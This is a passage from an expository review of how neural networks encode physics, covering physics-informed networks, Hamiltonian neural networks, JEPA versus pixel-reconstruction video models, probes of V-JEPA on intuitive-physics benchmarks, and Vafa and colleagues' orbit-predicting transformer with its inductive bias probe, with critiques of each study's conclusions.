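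The fourth quantity for fast convection was x − 30t, which is constant along the path of the wave. The best latent had a correlation of 0.94 with it, but this was because the latent tracked time, and t accounts for more than 99% of the variance in x − 30t. After Patil and colleagues removed the effect of t, the correlation in one network they examined fell from 0.96 to −0.04.

The method Patil and colleagues propose for diagnosing what a PINN has learned does not reliably show whether the network has solved its equation. A failed network can score higher than the null networks, and a network that has solved the heat equation can score about the same as them. The method also needs an independent solution to calculate the physical fields, and anyone who has that solution can measure the network's error directly. The method is mainly useful for showing what a failed network encodes instead,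 such as time in the convection example.

Whether a network fails on fast convection depends on its setup and training. *Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024) reports relative errors of 0.57 for an ordinary PINN and 0.09 for a modified design on convection at the same speed but with a different starting wave. Probing such a pair of networks would show how the encoding of a solution differs between a network that finds it and one that doesn't.

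### Searching for the layer that holds a quantity

Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, edit weights instead of activations. Their tool starts from a graph of how the physical quantities in an equation depend on one another. It then increases all the weights in one layer by a small random percentage and measures the relative change in each quantity calculated from the output. It assigns each quantity to the layer with the strongest effect on that quantity.

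They applied it to one PINN trained on the Burgers equation from t = 0 to t = 1 and repeated the random changes 100 times. The layers in the table run from 0, the earliest, to 6.

| Time window | Relative error | Average layer assigned | Quantities with the same layer as in the full training window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (full training window) | 3.9% | 5.71 | – |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5.4% | 3.00 | 2 of 7 |
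| 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.9% | 2.43 | 2 of 7 |
| 1 to 2 | 31.8% | 2.29 | 1 of 7 |

Patkhedkar and colleagues conclude that the links between layers and physical quantities shift before the output gets much worse. But most of the shift appears between measurements over the full training window and measurements over part of it. Both use the same network with the same weights, so a layer's sensitivity seems to depend on where one measures it, which makes it a poor guide to where the network stores a quantity.

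The assignments are also uncertain. In the full window, the assigned layer for six of the seven quantities had the strongest effect in only 23 to 35 of the 100 repeats. Two of these quantities, u_xx and ν u_xx, differ only by a constant factor, so their relative changes are identical and they count as one measurement. For viscosity, the assigned layer had the strongest effect in 69 repeats, but changing it usually moved the output opposite to the direction physics predicts. Viscosity was fixed throughout training, so training did not require the network to represent it separately.

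Patkhedkar and colleagues also trained a PINN on a damped oscillator, using both its known path and its equation of motion. Within the training window, which ended at t = 1, the error was 1.1%. After that, the loss did not enforce the equation, and the prediction stopped following it. The predicted position stopped oscillating and drifted to about x = −1.19, while the true position settles towards x = 0. This PINN had learned part of one trajectory, so its accuracy within the training window is not evidence that it learned a law that holds across conditions.

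### Applying the equation to hidden layers

A PINN's loss constrains the hidden layers only through the output. In *Learning to Think in Physics*, Jia, Yin and colleagues (2026) apply the physical equation directly to the hidden layers. They train diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, to produce fields such as the pressure of a fluid in porous rock. They argue that a penalty on the output alone lets such a model rely on shortcuts, and that training hidden layers to encode valid physical fields prevents this.

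Their method, REPA-P, attaches a small readout to a hidden layer, which turns the activations at each position into physical quantities. Leaving out a factor that depends on the noise level, the loss is

L = L_data + c_out‖R(x̂)‖² + c_mid‖R(z)‖²

where x̂ is the model's output, z is the field read from the hidden layer and R measures violations of the equation and boundary conditions. Jia and colleagues discard the readouts after training, so the finished model costs no more to run.

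For the electric potential around point charges, the extra penalty cut the average residual from 0.381 to 0.128. Attaching the readout at the output layer instead, with no penalty on the earlier hidden layers, cut it to 0.188, about three-quarters of the improvement. For flow through porous rock, attaching the readout at the output layer gave just over half of the improvement.

The test of shortcuts used a design problem in which the model places material to make a structure as stiff as possible. Jia and colleagues tested it on new boundary conditions, meaning arrangements of supports that were not in the training data. The table shows the average error in compliance, a measure of how much the structure deforms under load. The bottleneck is the narrow middle of the network, between the encoder and the decoder.

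| Position of the extra readout | Familiar boundary conditions | New boundary conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.24% | 7.93% |
| Encoder | 4.17% | 9.07% |
| Bottleneck | 7.21% | 5.05% |
| Decoder | 8.67% | 10.02% |
| Output | 7.47% | 7.98% |

The original model did slightly better on the new boundary conditions than on familiar ones, so these results show no sign of a shortcut for the method to remove. The encoder readout more than halved the error on familiar conditions but raised it on new ones. Jia and colleagues list 4.17% and 5.05% side by side in their main results, although the two figures come from models with readouts in different places. The error also depended on the weight of the penalty, and three of the six weights they tried gave a larger error on familiar conditions than no readout.

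It is also unclear how much the physics in the penalty contributed. In a turbulence task, the penalty only favoured smooth fields and zero velocity fluctuations at a wall. It contained no equation of fluid motion, yet reconstruction improved from 37.6 to 40.0 decibels on a standard measure of image quality. The benefit may come partly from an extra training signal in the middle of the network. Training the same readouts to reproduce the target fields would test this, but Jia and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

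The penalty changed the hidden layers. The CKA similarity between models trained with and without it was high at most layers but dropped sharply near the bottleneck. Jia and colleagues also found a lower residual in the fields read from the hidden layers. This is weak evidence that the model has discovered physics, because training minimised that residual.

### Building physics into the architecture

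Another way to obtain physical structure is to design the network so that it can't avoid it. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, did this for conserved energy. Their network receives a position q and a momentum p and outputs a single number H. It predicts the rates of change from the derivatives of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For the mass on a spring, H = (q² + p²)/2 gives dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, the correct equations of motion. Whatever function the network learns, H stays constant along the predicted path, because

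dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The loss is the error in the predicted rates of change, as it would be for an ordinary network, so the conserved quantity H comes from the architecture. The network necessarily uses H, because every prediction is a derivative of it.

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one on the motion of a spring, and the two had almost equal test losses, 0.036 and 0.037. When each network was used to simulate the motion over time, the mean squared error in energy was 0.00038 for the Hamiltonian network and 0.17 for the ordinary one. On measurements from a real pendulum, the Hamiltonian network had the higher test loss, 0.0060 against 0.0022, because it can't represent the energy the pendulum loses to friction.

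#### Where the advantage comes from

In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested whether conservation of energy explains the better simulations by separating the assumptions built into the design. They compared the Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which output the rates of change directly and leave a numerical solver to calculate the path.

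On simulated pendulums, the error in energy depended on how accurately a network predicted the path. Hamiltonian networks predicted paths better than neural ODEs, but at the same path error they conserved the true energy no better. This is possible because they exactly conserve the learned Hamiltonian H, which can differ from the true energy. Training makes the derivatives of H accurate, but small errors in them can add up to a large difference between H and the true energy.

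The same calculation applies to both kinds of network. Suppose the error in the predicted rates of change has size at most δ. The true dynamics conserve energy, so only this error can change the true energy along the predicted path. After a time T, the energy is wrong by at most T × δ × the steepest slope of the true energy function. In Gruver and colleagues' simulations, the energy error of both kinds of network grew roughly in proportion to time.

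Gruver and colleagues also tried to produce Hamiltonian structure by adding a penalty to the loss of a neural ODE. Rates of change come from some function H only if their derivatives satisfy a symmetry condition. For the spring, with predicted rates f = dq/dt and g = dp/dt, the condition is ∂f/∂q + ∂g/∂p = 0. The penalty applied when the network violated the general condition. Even with the best weight for the penalty, long-term predictions hardly improved. In larger systems, the networks that satisfied the condition more closely sometimes predicted worse.

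A much simpler assumption accounted for most of the advantage. Gruver and colleagues built into a neural ODE the rule that velocity is the rate of change of position, so the network had to learn only the acceleration. On many systems, it matched the Hamiltonian network. The Hamiltonian network still did better when the coordinates were angles. In those coordinates, the formula for energy is much simpler than the formula for acceleration, so it is probably easier to learn. On a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, however, the plain neural ODE did better than both other networks.

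The difference mattered most for simulated robots, which have motors and make contact with the ground. Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot tested, while the networks that learned only acceleration did best. Those networks have the relation between position and velocity built in, which is also physical structure but holds whether or not a system conserves energy. Someone who saw only the Hamiltonian network's accurate predictions and its conserved internal quantity could easily have mistakenly credited energy conservation for the accuracy.

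## Predicting raw data or predicting a learned summary

Researchers often have simulations or recordings of a physical system but no equation to put in the loss. They can still train a network to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest. The network can predict the raw data, such as video pixels, or a summary of the data that it learns during training. Some researchers argue that predicting a summary leads networks to encode physics, while predicting pixels leads them to encode surface detail.

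### Three ways to predict missing data

A masked autoencoder fills in hidden pixels. An encoder turns the visible part of a clip x into activations, and a decoder turns these into a reconstruction x̂. The loss is

L = ⟨(x̂(m) − x(m))²⟩

where m marks the hidden pixels. VideoMAE, a widely used version for video, hides the same patches in every frame so that the network can't copy them from a neighbouring frame.

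A next-frame predictor instead receives the last few frames and outputs the following one:

L = ⟨‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁‖²⟩

This is next-state prediction with a whole frame as the state.

Latent prediction replaces the raw target with a learned one. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder f summarises one stretch of data, xᵢ, and also the stretch after it, xᵢ₊₁. A predictor g then estimates the later summary from the earlier one:

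L = ⟨‖g(f(xᵢ)) − f(xᵢ₊₁)‖²⟩

This loss has a useless solution. If the encoder outputs the same constant for every clip, the prediction is always right and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy, VICReg, adds two terms for a summary z with d coordinates:

v(z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(var(zⱼ) + ε))

c(z) = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Here C is the covariance matrix of the summaries and ε is a small constant. The variance term v penalises any coordinate with a standard deviation below 1, which rules out a constant summary. The covariance term c penalises correlated coordinates, because otherwise all d coordinates could be copies of a single quantity.

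Other JEPAs compute the target summary with a second encoder and send no gradient through it. The second encoder's weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's. Another remedy, SIGReg, projects the summaries onto random directions and pushes the values along each direction towards a normal distribution.

### What latent prediction keeps and what it drops

The one-unit example from the section on training losses shows why latent prediction might help. Suppose each frame contains a parameter a, such as viscosity, that is constant within each simulation and has a variance of 1 across simulations. Each frame also contains noise b, which has a variance of 4 and changes randomly from frame to frame. A one-unit network trained on reconstruction keeps b because it varies more than a.

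For latent prediction, let the summary be h = w_a a + w_b b, scaled to a variance of 1. The next summary is h′ = w_a a + w_b b′, where b′ is fresh noise. The correlation between h and h′ is w_a², so the best linear prediction has an error of 1 − w_a⁴. The error is zero only when w_b = 0, so the unit keeps a and drops b. Rescaling a would not change this result, although it would change the result for reconstruction.

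Now suppose b is the brightness of the scene and also stays constant during each simulation. Then h′ = h for any mixture of a and b, and the loss is zero whether the unit encodes the viscosity or the brightness. Latent prediction favours whatever is predictable, which may not be the physics. It can also drop physical quantities that are hard to predict, such as the velocities of small eddies in a turbulent flow.

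When the summary has only one unit, latent prediction can favour the oscillator's energy over its position. If x and v are independent with a variance of 1, a unit that holds x has an error of at least sin²Δt, because the next position also depends on v. A unit that holds the energy has no error, because the energy doesn't change. Wetzel and colleagues' Siamese network learned conserved quantities for a similar reason. With two units, the summary can hold x and v, so the loss can reach zero without either unit holding the energy.

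### Estimating the parameters of simulated systems

Qu, Morel and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems*, compared the two kinds of target on simulations of three systems. In each, they measured how well a readout could estimate two parameters:

- Active matter consists of rod-shaped particles that push on the fluid around them. The parameters are the strength of the push and how strongly the particles align.
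- In shear flow, layers of fluid slide past one another. The parameters are the Reynolds number, which compares inertia with viscosity, and the Schmidt number, which compares how fast momentum and mass spread.
- In Rayleigh–Bénard convection, a layer of fluid is heated from below and cooled from above. The parameters are the Rayleigh number, which compares buoyancy with viscosity, and the Prandtl number, which compares how fast momentum and heat spread.

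Qu and colleagues trained a separate JEPA and VideoMAE on each system, for six passes through the data. They then froze the encoders and fitted attentive probes to estimate the parameters. These probes are small networks that use attention to weight activations from different places before making an estimate.

Qu and colleagues also tested two networks designed for physics. MPP predicts the next frame. Its original training didn't include these three systems, so they fine-tuned all its weights to predict the parameters. DISCO infers an evolution rule from a short stretch of a simulation and uses it to continue the simulation. It had already been trained on the collection that contains all three systems, and they kept its weights frozen. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over the two parameters.

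| Network | Active matter | Shear flow | Convection |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.079 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| VideoMAE | 0.160 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| DISCO | 0.057 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| MPP, fully fine-tuned | 0.230 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

The JEPA's error was 51% lower than VideoMAE's on active matter, 43% lower on shear flow and 28% lower on convection. On shear flow, the JEPA also did better with a tenth of the labelled examples than VideoMAE did with all of them. With a tenth of the labels, the JEPA's error was 0.57 and VideoMAE's was 0.98. With half, the errors were 0.40 and 0.75.

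Qu and colleagues conclude that latent prediction consistently produces more physically informative activations than reconstructing pixels or predicting frames. MPP predicts raw frames, yet it had a lower error than the JEPA on convection and than VideoMAE on both convection and shear flow. But fine-tuning changed all of MPP's weights, so its scores don't show what its original training encoded.

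Qu and colleagues count DISCO as a latent predictor, which would support their conclusion, but its design could also explain its results. DISCO has to fit its description of the evolution rule, which depends on the parameters, into 384 numbers. In this respect, it is closer to SciNet, which also has a narrow layer, than to a JEPA.

#### What the comparison isolates

The JEPA and VideoMAE were trained on the same data, but they had different architectures as well as different targets. The JEPA used a convolutional encoder and VideoMAE used a transformer. Without scores for untrained versions of both, we can't tell how much of the gap between their scores comes from the architecture.

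The JEPA also predicted later frames, while VideoMAE filled gaps within the frames it received. A network can often fill a gap from the surrounding pixels without estimating the viscosity, but the viscosity affects how the flow looks several frames later. Predicting later frames might therefore help even if the target were pixels.

Six passes may also have been too few for VideoMAE, because autoencoders such as Balestriero and LeCun's learn low-variance components last.

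The readouts also received inputs of different sizes. For each image patch, the JEPA's encoder produced 128 numbers and VideoMAE's produced 3,072, which may make VideoMAE's activations harder to use when labels are scarce. Because an attentive probe is nonlinear, its score doesn't show whether either network encoded the parameters linearly.

A better test would be to train three copies of a convolutional encoder, one to predict hidden pixels, one to predict the pixels of later frames, and one to predict a learned summary of those frames. Fitting the same type of linear probe to each copy and to an untrained one would show how much each target contributes to the probe's accuracy.

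### Adding physical targets to a JEPA

Zhu and colleagues added their loss term for object positions to LeWorldModel, a JEPA that predicts the effects of actions. In their simplest test, one ball bounces freely while a planner pushes another towards a goal. LeWorldModel's predictor takes the current summary and a push as input, and the planner picks pushes whose predicted summary is close to the summary of the goal.

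LeWorldModel's summaries did not collapse, but they left out almost all information about the controlled ball, which was the one that mattered. The distance between two summaries correlated at 0.40 with how far the free ball had moved and at −0.0008 with how far the controlled ball had moved. Nonlinear probes couldn't recover the controlled ball's position either, so it was almost entirely missing rather than encoded in a complicated way. This resembles the brightness example. SIGReg requires the summaries to vary, but the free ball's position can supply that variation, and nothing in the loss requires the summary to include both balls.

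The extra term trains a small network to recover the objects' positions from the summary. Each object has a bounding box b = (x, y, width, height), and the target is a list of sums over the objects:

y = (Σᵢ cos(ω₁·bᵢ), Σᵢ sin(ω₁·bᵢ), Σᵢ cos(ω₂·bᵢ), …)

where each ω is a fixed set of spatial frequencies. This is called a spectral target. The sums don't depend on the order of the objects, so the network doesn't have to tell identical balls apart. Zhu and colleagues discard the small network after training.

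The table shows the correlation between true positions and probe readings, without and with the extra term.

| Free balls | Position probed | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled ball | 0.16 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 |
| | Free ball | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| 3 | Controlled ball | 0.24 → 1.00 | 0.12 → 1.00 |
| | Free balls | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.92 |
| 6 | Controlled ball | 0.42 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 1.00 |
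| | Free balls | 0.18 → 0.67 | 0.10 → 0.66 |

With one free ball, the planner's success rate over four steps rose from 1.1% to 92.4%. The planner relies on distances between summaries, so it could hardly have succeeded unless the summaries encoded the controlled ball's position. With three free balls, the term made their positions slightly harder to read from the summaries.

In four standard planning tasks, where LeWorldModel already did well, the success rate rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points, or 5 to 12 episodes out of 250. Zhu and colleagues' table shows that both probes improved in one of these tasks, Two-Room. The linear probe's error fell from 0.0038 to 0.0026, and the nonlinear probe's from 0.00018 to 0.00012. Yet they describe Two-Room as an exception in which the linear probe got worse and only the nonlinear probe improved.

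The result was mixed in Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The linear probe's error fell from 0.057 to 0.030, while the nonlinear probe's rose slightly, from 0.0055 to 0.0058. The original summary already contained the positions, and the extra term mainly made them easier to read linearly.

The bounding boxes came from the simulator, so these networks learned the positions from labels. The experiment shows that latent prediction can leave out a physical quantity and that training on the quantity restores it, but not that a JEPA would encode the quantity without labels.

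#### Readable summaries that are hard to predict

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PDE-JEPA*, tested whether summaries that are easy to probe are also useful for forecasting. They trained a JEPA on simulations of equations whose parameters vary, such as wave equations with different wave speeds. The JEPA predicted the summaries of hidden patches:

L = ⟨|P(E(visible patches))ᵢ − Ē(x)ᵢ|⟩

where the average is over the hidden patches i, P is the predictor, E is the encoder and Ē is its moving-average copy.

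In the systems probed, the JEPA's frozen activations gave better estimates of both the equation's parameters and the physical field at a given moment than a reconstruction network's did. The result for the field is surprising, because if latent prediction worked by discarding detail, the reconstruction network should recover the field better.

The results were different for forecasting, where Tan and colleagues trained a predictor to advance the summary step by step and converted the result back into a field. The JEPA-based forecasts of two-dimensional waves and a swirling fluid were worse than the reconstruction-based ones for parameters within the training range. Outside that range, they were better for waves and about as good for the fluid.

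Tan and colleagues blame the geometry of the summaries. Between time steps, the fluid's field changed direction by 31° on average, while the JEPA's summary changed direction by 60°. Sharper turns may make the summary's path harder to extrapolate. They froze the encoder and trained a small network to adjust the summaries so that their turns matched those of the field.

They then changed the predictor so that the rate of change of the adjusted summary q was

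dq/dt = C(q) + r₁D₁(q) + r₂D₂(q) + …

where each r is a rescaled physical parameter, and C and the D's are learned functions. Many physical equations have this form. In the equation for the swirling fluid, for example, viscosity multiplies one term. The table gives the relative error of the forecasts.

| Version | Fluid, familiar parameters | Fluid, new parameters | Waves, familiar parameters | Waves, new parameters |
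|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JEPA | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.363 | 0.502 |
| With adjusted geometry | 0.040 | 0.397 | 0.143 | 0.321 |
| With new predictor as well | 0.034 | 0.288 | 0.114 | 0.157 |

The adjusted summary is calculated from the original, so it contains no new information about the field, but the adjustment still more than halved the error for familiar parameters. A probe score that measures only how much information is present would not reflect this improvement. For waves with new parameters, the form of the predictor, which is part of the architecture rather than the loss, mattered about as much as the geometry.

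Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Phys-JEPA*, build measured variables directly into the summary. They split it into a physical part z and a remainder, and train a readout G on the physical part so that

G(zₜ) ≈ qₜ

G(ẑₜ₊ₕ) − G(zₜ) ≈ qₜ₊ₕ − qₜ

where q is the list of measured variables and ẑₜ₊ₕ is the predicted physical part H steps later. The first condition makes the variables readable from the summary, and the second makes the predicted change match the measured one.

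The forecasting improvements were small. Mean squared error fell from 0.1248 to 0.1227 for 24-step weather forecasts and from 0.801 to 0.774 for 192-step road traffic forecasts. On electricity use, the version with only the first condition did best at shorter horizons. Nie and colleagues list repeated runs with different seeds as future work, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The gain on traffic, which has no comparable law of motion, suggests that extra training targets can help even when they don't express a physical law.

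### Networks trained on natural video

Much of the case for latent prediction comes from V-JEPA, a JEPA trained on ordinary videos. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it with a method from infant research. They showed it pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, that differed in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolled behind a screen came out again. They measured "surprise" as the distance between V-JEPA's predicted summary of the next frames and the actual summary. V-JEPA passed if surprise was higher for the impossible video.

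V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA scored above chance even after training on 128 hours of video.

The results varied with the type of physics. A smaller V-JEPA scored 86% for object permanence on IntPhys, against 51% for untrained networks. But it showed no significant advantage over them for collisions, solidity or constancy of colour. On GRASP's test of whether unsupported objects fall, even the untrained networks scored 58%, so the videos must contain some cue unrelated to physics.

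Garrido and colleagues note that V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 had different training data as well as different objectives. The models' surprise scores also measure errors in different spaces. When a small ball vanishes, few pixels change, so ordinary texture errors in VideoMAEv2's pixel predictions could hide the effect even if its activations encode the ball.

#### Probing video encoders layer by layer

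Probes avoid this problem because they read the activations directly. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph and colleagues fitted linear probes to every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump even though it was trained to predict pixels. Smaller versions did not, possibly because of their size, data or loss.

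Joseph and colleagues made videos of a ball moving in one of eight directions at different speeds to find out which quantities become readable. Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the earliest layers. Direction became readable only around the layers where the IntPhys score jumped. Speed may be readable with little training because a faster ball changes more pixels between frames, so an untrained encoder would be a useful comparison.

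They then restricted attention in those layers to stop nearby patches and frames from exchanging information. The restriction that most disrupted direction lowered its R² from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on IntPhys from 78% to 62%. Accuracy at recognising objects in still images barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. Encoding direction and performing well on IntPhys therefore both depend on comparing nearby points in space and time.

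The probes for direction of motion and for impossible events used sets of activation directions that overlapped no more than random sets would. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network, unlike a physics engine, doesn't reuse one variable for both tasks. But detecting that a ball has suddenly reversed requires comparing its direction of motion at two times, which is a nonlinear operation. A network could use the encoded direction of motion for this and store the result along a different axis.

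#### How the readout changes the ranking

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares three families of networks. The V-JEPA networks predict summaries, the VideoMAE networks predict hidden pixels, and LTX-Video generates videos by removing noise. On the IntPhys2 benchmark, a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. MVP consists of pairs of nearly identical videos with opposite answers, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. Random guessing would give about 17% on IntPhys2 and 25% on MVP. The table shows the percentage correct at each network's best layer.

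| Network | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

How the models rank depends on the type of probe. On MVP, LTX-Video came first with a linear probe and last with an attentive one. On IntPhys2, the original VideoMAE came last with a linear probe and first with an attentive one. The linear probes received activations averaged over the whole clip, while the attentive probes could compare different moments, so the two types differ in their input as well as their flexibility.

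Networks trained with similar losses also differed widely. With linear probes on IntPhys2, VideoMAE-v2 scored highest and VideoMAE lowest. The test set had only 51 scenes, so each scene accounts for about two percentage points, and V-JEPA 2's score with an attentive probe had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs.

When Punzo and colleagues matched the size of the V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders, most differences between the two families were not statistically significant. V-JEPA did significantly better on MVP, but the training data still differed. Pixel prediction doesn't prevent a network from encoding the information needed for these tests, even though VideoMAEv2 had poor surprise scores.

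Video generators also encode physical quantities, although they often produce physically impossible videos. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that probes can read the motion of simulated objects from these networks, and that this information builds up inside the network rather than coming straight from its input. However, Jain and Wu's velocity probes failed on the generator Wan 2.2.

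## Orbit prediction: fine-tuning tests and frozen probes disagree

A probe examines a network without changing it. Researchers can also test a network by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small new task, and seeing how it handles cases where the new data don't determine the answer. Both methods have been applied to a transformer that predicts planetary orbits. After fine-tuning, its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation. Yet a linear probe could recover gravitational forces from its hidden layers.

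### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the bodies' positions every week or every six months and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. They divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer outputs a probability for each bin.

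The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

Accurate orbits don't require a theory of gravity. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from geometric rules, such as that each orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained those rules with a force between any two masses,

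F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers tides and cannonballs. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that both men's models worked about equally well on the original task, and that Newton's contribution was ideas that carried over to new ones. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested the transformer on tasks it hadn't been trained for.

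### What fine-tuning on forces produced

In the first test, they fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, at most about ten per planet, and it predicted the rest poorly. As a check, they built an "oracle" that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and averages the forces from the two most similar labelled states. The oracle did well, so the labels were enough for a method that knew which states were alike.

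This test depends less on the inverse-square law than it seems, because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the strongest force on each planet was 1. Most planets have nearly circular orbits, so the rescaled force on them hardly varies. It stays at roughly 0.8 or more for six planets, but falls to about 0.69 for Mars and 0.43 for Mercury. An arrow of length 1 pointing at the sun would be nearly right for most planets, whatever the law of gravity, so the fine-tuned transformer failed at a simpler task than recovering Newton's law.

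In the second test, Vafa and colleagues looked for a law in the transformer's predictions. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force, without rescaling, in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for other systems, using five samples that they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
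|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

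That conclusion goes further than the evidence. According to the paper's appendix, each galaxy is a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and all the predictions come from the same fine-tuned network. The formulas differ because of the draw and the search, not because the galaxies are of different kinds. Some of the formulas are also nearly trivial. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, as in the training data, it never exceeds 0.001, so the formula for Galaxy 2 is practically a constant. The results show a more ordinary failure, in that the predictions follow no simple formula.

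The transformer also lacked the planet's mass, which the oracle received. The simulation leaves out the pull of planets on one another, and the star barely moves, so a planet's path depends on the star's mass but hardly at all on the planet's own. Yet the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which varies by a factor of 10,000 between systems, so the path isn't enough to work out the force's strength. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by adding two labelled points from each test system to the fine-tuning data, but the transformer then had to memorise a separate constant for each system.

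A further experiment avoids most of this problem. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies of similar mass, with positions measured from their common centre of mass. The two distances from the centre give the ratio of the masses, and the orbital period gives their sum. Symbolic regression on this transformer's force predictions returned m₁/exp(r). The force now correctly rises with mass and falls with distance, but the formula is still wrong. This is better evidence than the five-galaxy result that the transformer did not learn Newton's law.

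### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one function of a system's state, so Vafa and colleagues designed a test that covers many functions, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from limited data in some ways rather than others. If a network has learned the true states of a system, it should extrapolate in ways that depend only on those states.

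The procedure starts by making many small datasets in which the output is a randomly chosen function of the state. It then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and compares the copies' predictions on new inputs. For a system with finitely many states and outputs of 0 or 1, there are two measures:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

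Each probability is an average over pairs of inputs and over the fine-tuned copies. R-IB is low if the network treats two descriptions of one state as different, and D-IB is low if it treats different states as the same.

For example, suppose a frog hops between two lily pads, starting on pad 1. The input is a list of its moves, and the state is the pad where it ends up. There are four ways to label each pad 0 or 1, and we fine-tune a separate copy of a network on each labelling. The only training inputs are "stay", with pad 1's label, and "right", with pad 2's label.

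Suppose the network uses only the last move. It then gives every input ending in "stay" the label that "stay" had in training. No training example ends in "left", so it always predicts 0 for inputs that do. The table shows its predictions for three new inputs.

| Labels of pads 1 and 2 | "Stay, stay" (pad 1) | "Right, left" (pad 1) | "Right, stay" (pad 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
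| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two inputs lead to the same pad, but their predictions agree in only two of the four copies, so R-IB is 0.5. Pairing each of them with the third input, which leads to the other pad, gives eight comparisons. The predictions agree in six, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that predicted labels from the pads would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two pads receive the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect score is 1. On that scale, our network scores 0 and 0.5.

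Neither R-IB nor D-IB means much alone, because a network that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, while one that guesses at random has the reverse.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer, each on 100 labelled examples of a different linear function of the orbital state. Because states and outputs are continuous, they measured how similar the predictions for two inputs were across the copies, then compared this with the similarity of the oracle's predictions. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

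#### Results on a line and on a game board

Vafa and colleagues also tested five kinds of network on rows of positions and on the board game Othello. The networks did well on rows of two or three positions and worse as the rows got longer. With five positions, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68, although every next move it chose was legal.

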